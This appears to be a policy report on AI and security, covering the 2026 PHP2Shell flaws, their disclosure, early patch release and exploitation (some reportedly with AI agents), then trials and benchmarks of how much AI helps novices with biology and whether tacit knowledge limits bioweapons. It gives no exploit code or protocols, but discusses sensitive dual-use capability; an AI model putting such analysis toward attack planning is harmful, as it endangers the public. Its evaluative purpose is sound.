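About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, the language whose October 2026 fixes set off a rush of faulty attack programs. Few people maintain it. The project has one full-time employee, according to *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* in Tom's Hardware.

In 2024, a human PHP developer first noticed the problem behind one of the two flaws while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, and every proposed repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus, and work on a repair stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

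The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it made the problem its top priority only on 11 August, when AI-assisted research made the danger clear. That day, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. The security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. Since several teams found the problem within two weeks, a capable attacker could probably find it too.

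The public fix came 71 days after Calif's report. The maintainers first gave the fix to large web hosts and software distributors under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until 22 October. The flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online two days before that. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies spread after it deleted the original.

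Early the next day Chainguard, a software supplier, released the fix to its own customers. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while other users were still waiting for it, and published the official version later that day, one day ahead of schedule. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by citing reports of attacks, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives Lorenc's worry some support, as it reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. But the early release protected Chainguard's customers at some risk to everyone else.

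Amazon's finding also complicates OpenAI's claim, reported in Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The claim may be true, since Calif had a working attack two months before Amazon saw anything. But nobody has established when the attackers started, and they could have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks. On 22 October, Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew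 of no successful attacks.

That changed on 24 October, when attackers got into decoy servers that a security researcher had set up to observe them. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (2026). The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) described a break-in at a European government body, with signs that the attackers had used AI agents.

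By 29 October the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, also reported a claim by the Israeli company Dream that suspected Chinese attackers had compromised 24 firewalls (devices that filter a network's traffic) from a list of 240 targets. The attackers concentrated on two firewalls that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation. Dream found traces of Claude Code and Chinese AI models in the operation. CISA declined to comment on the report, so the public account rests mainly on Dream's own evidence.

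In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the response had been an overreaction. The small number of known victims does not settle this, because the shutdowns and early patching may have kept it small. In *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), Whittaker credits the advance distribution of the fix, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The same leak could have done much more damage if the flaws had been easier to exploit.

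### Finding flaws and fixing them

Sandle (2026) argues in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox* that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them, and PHP's records support this. Between 1 July and 21 October 2026, the security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. Such a project may need more maintainers before it can benefit from AI that is better at finding flaws.

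Installing fixes is slower still. A PHP security engineer explained in Barnes' *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026) that a browser can update itself, but a PHP fix takes longer to reach a server. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15 per cent) used versions that the project no longer repairs, and only 85,000 (less than 2 per cent) had been running the latest version available before the emergency. Not all of these systems were vulnerable, but Cisco researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable ones might never get a patch.

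### Speed and scale against access and monitoring

The main reason to expect attackers to gain is that defenders install patches slowly. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have a working attack, while defenders have to test each patch in case it breaks something. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a shortage of skilled labour also used to limit the number of attacks, and that AI is removing this limit.

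An attacker also needs only one way in. Suppose a program has 100 equally hidden flaws and its developer fixes 90 of them. An attacker who finds 10 of the original 100 at random has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that is still unfixed. If the developer fixes 99, the chance falls to 10 per cent, so most of the protection comes from the last few repairs.

Similar AI models are likely to find similar flaws rather than a random selection, as when Calif and OpenAI found the same PHP problem. A developer who searches first with the best model may therefore remove most of the flaws that attackers would have found with a comparable one. This is the strongest argument for giving developers early access, provided that they can repair the flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

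Defenders have other advantages. The maker of a commercial program can give an AI the full source code, while an attacker usually has only the finished product. Makers of open-source software such as PHP don't have this advantage, because anyone can read the code. One patch can also protect every user who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that only attackers had known about, and a patch came out before they exploited the flaw.

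Defenders who miss a flaw may still detect an attack through monitoring. AI attackers have so far tended to leave obvious traces, and security companies told Just Security that AI had cut their investigations from hours to minutes. IBM found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. But these organisations may also be richer and better run, so AI may not account for all of the savings.

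Defenders are clearing out old flaws, but new software could cancel some of these gains by adding more. People with little programming expertise now use AI to write programs, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that poor code is entering company systems and open-source projects.

### The British advice

The NCSC thinks AI can ultimately be good for security if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers. On 30 March 2026 it reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 an attempt, but that none could finish. Within weeks Mythos Preview had finished a simulation of this kind, and OpenAI's Astra models have since done so on a much better-defended network. The NCSC also found that attempts were cheap and that AI attackers were fairly easy to detect, and both are still true.

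Its practical advice does not depend on the overtaken results. On 1 May, according to SQ Magazine, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers more flaws. The NCSC advises them to patch internet-facing systems first and then work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. It also wants them to install updates automatically wherever possible. Automatic updates would have shortened the dangerous period for PHP users after 21 October, but could not have helped anyone on 17 October or anyone using a version that no longer gets updates.

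"We all have systems we can't patch," said NCSC official Paul Chichester, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*. He recommended exposing fewer systems, dealing with old ones, tightening access controls and designing networks to account for systems that can't be patched. A well-designed network can stop an intruder who has taken over one old machine from reaching everything else.

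### Who is left exposed

AI can make defenders safer on average while making some of them less safe. Suppose 900 well-run organisations each have a 2 per cent chance of a break-in every year, and 100 poorly equipped ones each have a 10 per cent chance. The expected total is 28 break-ins a year. If AI halves the risk for the first group but raises it to 15 per cent for the second, the expected total falls to 24, but the expected number in the second group rises from 10 to 15.

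Security researchers call the second group "trailing-edge" organisations. They have little money and rely on old systems, so they cannot make much use of AI themselves but still face attackers who have it. They probably include many of the small businesses that have become worth targeting because attacks are cheaper. Countries can be in a similar position if their defenders lose access to the best models, as happened briefly in June 2026 when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

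Early-access programmes do not reach most of these organisations directly. The organisations benefit when a large supplier repairs a product they use, but only if the supplier still supports their version and they install the repair. If a device no longer gets updates, its owner can only isolate it, replace it or accept the risk. Replacement is hardest for organisations that kept old equipment because they could not afford anything newer.

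## Tests of how much AI helps people in biology

Biology has no safe equivalent of a cyber range, so researchers test parts of the problem. Knowledge benchmarks give a model exam questions. In other trials, people work with or without AI, either on written or coding problems at a computer or on routine physical tasks in a laboratory. AI does very well on the exam questions and clearly helps people with the written problems, but nobody has yet shown that it helps novices much in the laboratory.

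The first sizeable human studies came out in January 2024. RAND had teams plan a fictional biological attack, and expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and teams with only the internet. OpenAI gave planning questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND's chatbots sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI supplied a research version with weaker safeguards. Both studies tested models that are now long out of date, and both assessed only written answers.

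### Knowledge benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. On a question with five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Expert virologists average about 22 per cent on the test.

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists tested on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR essay (2026) by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about 61 per cent on the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives almost the same score for a revised version that makes shortcuts to the answer harder to find. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, switched off some of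 the model's safeguards and left out any questions the model refused, so an ordinary user might get much less help than the score suggests.

Such tests can still rank one model above another, since the best score is 61 per cent, but critics call them saturated. METR argues that benchmarks alone can no longer rule out danger, because models now beat experts on most of them. Anthropic left several biology tests out of its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had saturated them. The newest scores are not all higher. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test but worse on two others, one of them on molecular biology.

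Another complaint is that outsiders cannot see many of the questions. Developers and testers have good reasons to keep them private, since published questions can end up in a model's training data and some could help an attacker. But readers then have to trust the tester's judgement about what a high score means. Developers have also been inconsistent about disclosing human trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its planning study the year before. Anthropic's trial had groups of just eight to ten people.

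Exam questions don't show whether a model can use what it knows, a limitation that *ABC-Bench* (2026) identifies in earlier tests. It instead gives AI agents tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. The team also had an OpenAI model write instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully completed a routine procedure. That result applies to a well-equipped laboratory with a robot, which few lone novices have.

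Agents do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and their improvement after one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. The marking was based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for choosing a different but sensible experiment. Still, a novice would have to rely on the AI for this kind of judgement and would not know enough to give it the hints.

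OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data. It uses raw data because older benchmarks often rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, and real laboratory data is messier. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another OpenAI test, which checks whether models can predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. Models cannot have memorised unpublished results, but 21 experiments is a small sample. Like the cyber puzzles, all of these tests measure what a model can do alone, not how much it helps people.

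### Novices at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest public trial of novices on biology problems. The team recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. Both groups worked through eight sets of "in silico" (computer-based) tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

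The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or roughly 3.5 times as high. Given the 5 per cent baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12 to 27 per cent with AI. Even the low end would be a substantial gain, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

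On the virology test, novices with AI averaged 27.7 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for novices without AI and 22.2 per cent for experts. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult AI or colleagues. The comparison shows that AI can bring a novice up to the level of a specialist working quickly and alone. A specialist with more time, or with the same AI, might do much better.

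The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. Novices who deferred more to AI tended to do better, as would be expected when the AI knows more than its user.

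The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. The novices may also have scored higher because some had seen the answers. A few participants found the exact questions online, and the team ended data collection for that test early in response, but some may have seen the answers before then.

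AI did not improve novices' scores on one set, a long design exercise for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58.2 per cent without AI and 53.4 per cent with it. The team thinks AI did not help because participants already had the paper and did not need to search. If so, part of AI's advantage on other sets came from finding the right material. This is uncertain, because the team also left out part of the instructions for this exercise by mistake.

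The trial showed a large effect, but in a small group of people. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding or long-form exercise. Alternating is a good way to cancel out differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample for generalising to novices.

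### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where they attempted five routine tasks that stand in for more worrying work.

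Staff taught participants safety but not technique. Participants had to work out which materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. AI tools were blocked for the internet group, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure of success, which the team registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

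Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive and growing. In that task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The difference was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but one positive result among several comparisons is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the registered analysis.

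The result surprised most forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median predictions of 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, perhaps because people who know a technique well forget how hard it was to learn. The comparison is rough, since only 17 virologists took part.

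*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in which, by contrast, the group with AI did better. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day task, five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with the internet alone. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still give the AI group at least this large a lead about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

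After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but also says that only one more person succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two. With either figure, the sample is far too small to support a conclusion.

| Trial | People | Models | Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
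| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several from 2025 | Correct answers at a computer | About 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio between 2.63 and 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Several from mid-2025 | All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio of success rates between 0.24 and 2.62 |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | Laboratory task at first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Too few people for a useful estimate |

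### Why the results differ

Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two larger trials' results. In the laboratory trial, four people in the AI group completed the core tasks. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, as it did in the computer-based trial, roughly 17 people, or about 23 per cent of the group, would have completed them.

The age of the models does not explain the difference between the trials either, because both used much the same generation. But it does limit what we can learn from either trial about current models. METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. Comparing a late 2026 benchmark score with a mid-2025 laboratory result therefore mixes up the difference between written and physical work with the difference between old and new models.

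The most obvious difference is the physical work. Even with a correct written answer, someone in a laboratory still has to handle the equipment, notice when something looks wrong and keep contamination out for days. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the trial, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The Los Alamos team had a more basic problem in early trials, when a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

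There is a wider dispute about how much of the gap comes from this kind of practical skill, and how much it would hinder a real attacker. But bad advice also played a part. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. That task began with a choice of materials and method that people could make entirely at a computer, where AI should have been most useful.

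The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used the right materials and the right method. Of those, 12 succeeded, a hands-on success rate of 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent implied by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well may also be better at the hands-on work. The recount also covers only the AI group, so it cannot show how far ahead of the internet group better advice would have put them.

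Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. This is the best reason to think a repeat of the trial would show more uplift. It also qualifies the computer trial's finding about deference, because deferring to a model helps only when the model is right.

Novices also differ in how well they get help from a model. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although an image might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Yet people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells. A specialist can ask a precise question and spot a bad reply, but novices may not know what to ask. In tests at a computer, novices who had AI and said they were 100 per cent sure of an answer were right only about 45 per cent of the time, though novices without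 AI were right even less often.

The laboratory trial was also weaker than its size suggests. Its designers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that, by the designers' later calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would therefore probably have missed a real rise from 6.6 per cent to about 12.4 per cent. The trial was much more likely to detect a very large effect, and it gives fairly good evidence that AI in mid-2025 had no such effect on these tasks.

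The Los Alamos team instead argues that such studies should give up on statistical significance and record in detail where and how AI helps each person. It also recommends tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that there is room for improvement. Active Site's core tasks were nearly that hard, and each group had a handful of successes. Very hard tasks work well if AI helps a lot, but if it helps only a little, almost everyone fails with or without it, and the detailed records become the most informative part of the study.

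AI looks more useful in those records than in the final results. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI users also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. An unfinished experiment produces nothing, but someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, so the trial's success rates could be too low for a real attacker, who would not have to stop when the trial ended. The rates could also be too high for someone without a laboratory, because the trial spared its participants the work of obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous process.

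### Newer models and trained specialists

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published laboratory trial of a model released that year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence about novices doing laboratory work. Forecasters who had seen that trial's result did not expect a repeat to change much. Parry and colleagues report that their median prediction was 7 per cent success for people using 2026 models, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. The forecasters made those predictions before the recount of bad advice was published, and their first predictions had been far too high.

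They raised their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial with a larger effect, in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many things that the trial does not test.

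Most public evidence on how newer models affect human users comes from tests of written planning. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical mistake, any of which would make the work fail.

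The biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the internet group, but their plans still contained an average of 4.3 critical mistakes. The best plan had two, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Five plans that the model wrote on its own averaged 4.0 critical mistakes, which suggests that the biologists added little to what the model could do alone.

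People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, compared with 5.6 in an earlier trial of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The older model may not have been better, because the earlier trial let people spread their hours over four days instead of three. Groups of ten people are also too small to rule out chance as the cause of such a small difference.

In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists in biology and chemistry questioned Mythos Preview about their own fields. The typical specialist thought it saved meaningful time, but none gave it the top rating, which was for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Several said it helped most with topics they knew least about. One cautioned that people are also worst at spotting mistakes outside their own field, so the help may have seemed better than it was. The specialists also found the model overconfident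 and prone to needlessly complicated solutions.

Anthropic has since made a stronger claim about a later model. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, it says that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. The claim does not cover how much a specialist gains from using the model in a laboratory.

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested trained specialists, and this may be the most important gap. Specialists already have the practical skills that novices lacked, and they can recognise bad advice, so moderate help could bring them closer to success than a lot of help would bring a novice. Some evidence suggests that AI helps specialists less with laboratory work too. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less with laboratory experiments, according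 to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. But the report covers ordinary scientific work, not a controlled trial, and researchers who run experiments every day may need less help with them.

METR suggests running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check what scores on quicker benchmarks mean. Time and staff are bigger obstacles than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the reported $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year, and few people can run such studies. Specialists would be harder to recruit than students. Researchers can decide beforehand what counts as success for an established procedure. This is much harder for new research, where nobody yet knows the right answer and the work itself may need closer oversight.

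## Whether knowledge is what stops biological attacks

Trials can show whether AI helps people do biology, but how much that help raises the risk of an attack depends on what has stopped attackers until now. If they have mainly lacked knowledge, AI could remove the biggest obstacle. Sceptics think that practical skill, organisation, materials and motive have held attackers back more, and that AI can do much less about those.

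### Lessons from past programmes

In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, drew on the former American and Soviet programmes to argue that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon. Her later essay *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at an institute in Russia for production at a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until the institute's scientists came to work beside them. The plant took five years to produce the weapon, partly because the staff had to adapt the process to their site, and the result differed from the original.

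Poor management also hampered the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, describes how secrecy, shortages and political interference led Soviet staff to concentrate on following procedure, and even to fake results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. These problems slowed the Soviet programme but did not stop it from producing hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. A small secret group has far fewer resources than a superpower, though it may also have much smaller aims.

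The best-known group of this kind is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet uncovered, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. The cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists, Peter Bergen writes in *CTC Sentinel* (2026). Its biological attacks failed, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used a chemical weapon. Bergen also writes that Islamic State taxed a population larger than New York City's at its height but never developed an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction.

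These cases show that money and recruits do not readily produce working weapons, but they are less reassuring about AI. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. A persistent group that keeps getting stuck is the sort that a patient adviser could help most. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that Seiichi Endo, the cult's lead biologist, might have succeeded with an AI laboratory assistant. Nobody can test that claim, but the cult's failure without such an assistant does not refute it.

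The rarity of biological attacks may have more to do with motive than with skill. Bergen points out that terrorists tend to stick with simple methods that work. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as died in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. The FBI attributed those letters to a leading US government biological weapons researcher. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and hardly any of the recipients have attacked anyone.

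Knowledge alone does not produce attacks, but spreading it could still be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million wants to carry out a biological attack, one in 10,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated. Among a billion people, 1,000 have the motive, but the expected number with both motive and skill is only 0.1. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would be 10. In this example, almost no expert has the motive, but lack of skill stops nearly everyone who does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a similar worry about malicious people of otherwise average ability. Sceptics have to argue that AI cannot give people the skill so easily.

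### Whether skill can be put into words

Some practical skills are much easier to describe than others. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* distinguishes "somatic" tacit knowledge, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, from "weak" tacit knowledge, the small adjustments to a procedure that scientists could write down but usually don't. AI advice may do little to build somatic knowledge but could supply much of the weak kind. The paper also suggests that AI could help with "communal" knowledge, which comes from combining several fields, because a model can draw on all of them.

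Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes "communal" knowledge, which is harder to replace. In her account, a team develops this knowledge together, no single member fully has it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Individuals also do things essential to an experiment without realising it. If she is right, much of this knowledge was never in any text that a model could learn from, and a secret programme would struggle to build it up because precautions against discovery get in the way of learning.

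Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), written for RAND. They argue that safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they assume that an attacker needs tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, they define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily express, so a skill is no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words. They break technical work down into "elements of success" and argue that a model can describe each one. If so, a motivated user may not need an apprenticeship.

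Brent and McKelvey's first piece of evidence is the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, relied heavily on online sources, and worked through unexpected problems himself. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also review earlier efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, which they take as proof that text can convey such work. Finally, they questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory procedure involving a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate.

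Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover every element of success, including the help AI gives people who already have some skill. In a June 2025 preprint, they warned that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to make much difference.

One weakness is the definition of tacit knowledge. Showing that people can describe many supposedly tacit skills reduces the number that count as tacit, but doesn't establish how many of the rest an attacker would need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who does not name the RAND paper, objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as a set of laboratory tips that simply haven't been written down yet.

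The comparison with explosives is also doubtful. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained person making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Breivik is also a single success, and his case doesn't show how many others tried something similar and gave up. He had no chatbot, so his case is evidence of what persistence and the internet can achieve, but not much evidence of what AI would add.

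The conversations with the models tested whether the instructions were correct, but nobody had to carry them out. In Active Site's trial, novices did have to do lab work, and newer models gave them no clear advantage, partly because of bad advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot spot a model's errors, and that even perfect instructions do not teach them to adapt to local conditions. Her first point will weaken as models make fewer mistakes, but her second will hold unless models also become good at diagnosing problems from a user's reports or pictures.

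Brent and McKelvey have some support on this. Bengio and colleagues accept that AI can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, whose team was shocked by how well o3 did on its virology test, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because, unlike a model, they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind.

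Even a user who overcame all these problems would have a biological agent, not yet a weapon. The later stages require other kinds of expertise, and both the American and Soviet programmes had agents fail partway through. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that researchers had no detailed account of how better access to information raises the risk across the whole process. Brent and McKelvey give good reasons to stop treating tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier, but they do not show that a novice can now get past it.

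### Agents, biological tools and automated laboratories

Most of this dispute is about chatbots that advise a person working in a lab. AI agents could change the dispute by doing some of the work themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, considers what happens when agents use specialised biological software in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

Such software can predict what a genetic change will do or propose new proteins, but it is hard to use because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data and interpret technical output. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the AlphaFold database and was soon confused. An AI agent could take over much of this work, which would give more people access to existing abilities without advancing the science. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological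 Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents for RAND and found that they could manage initial interactions with such tools. It called for further tests of whether agents can also design things with them.

Automated laboratories challenge the sceptical argument more directly, because robots could do laboratory work that a novice lacks the skill to do. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes "cloud laboratories" as fully automated facilities, paired with AI agents, that customers use remotely. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warned that partial automation could spread laboratory skills that have historically been barriers.

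For now, few people can use such a laboratory. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a forum post by a biosecurity researcher, counts only a handful of commercial providers. Contracts at one reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Customers have to adapt each procedure to the provider's software and equipment, with help from staff who will ask what the work is for. The service is better suited to repeating one procedure many times than to small, unusual projects. The author still recommends building in safeguards now, because automation will improve.

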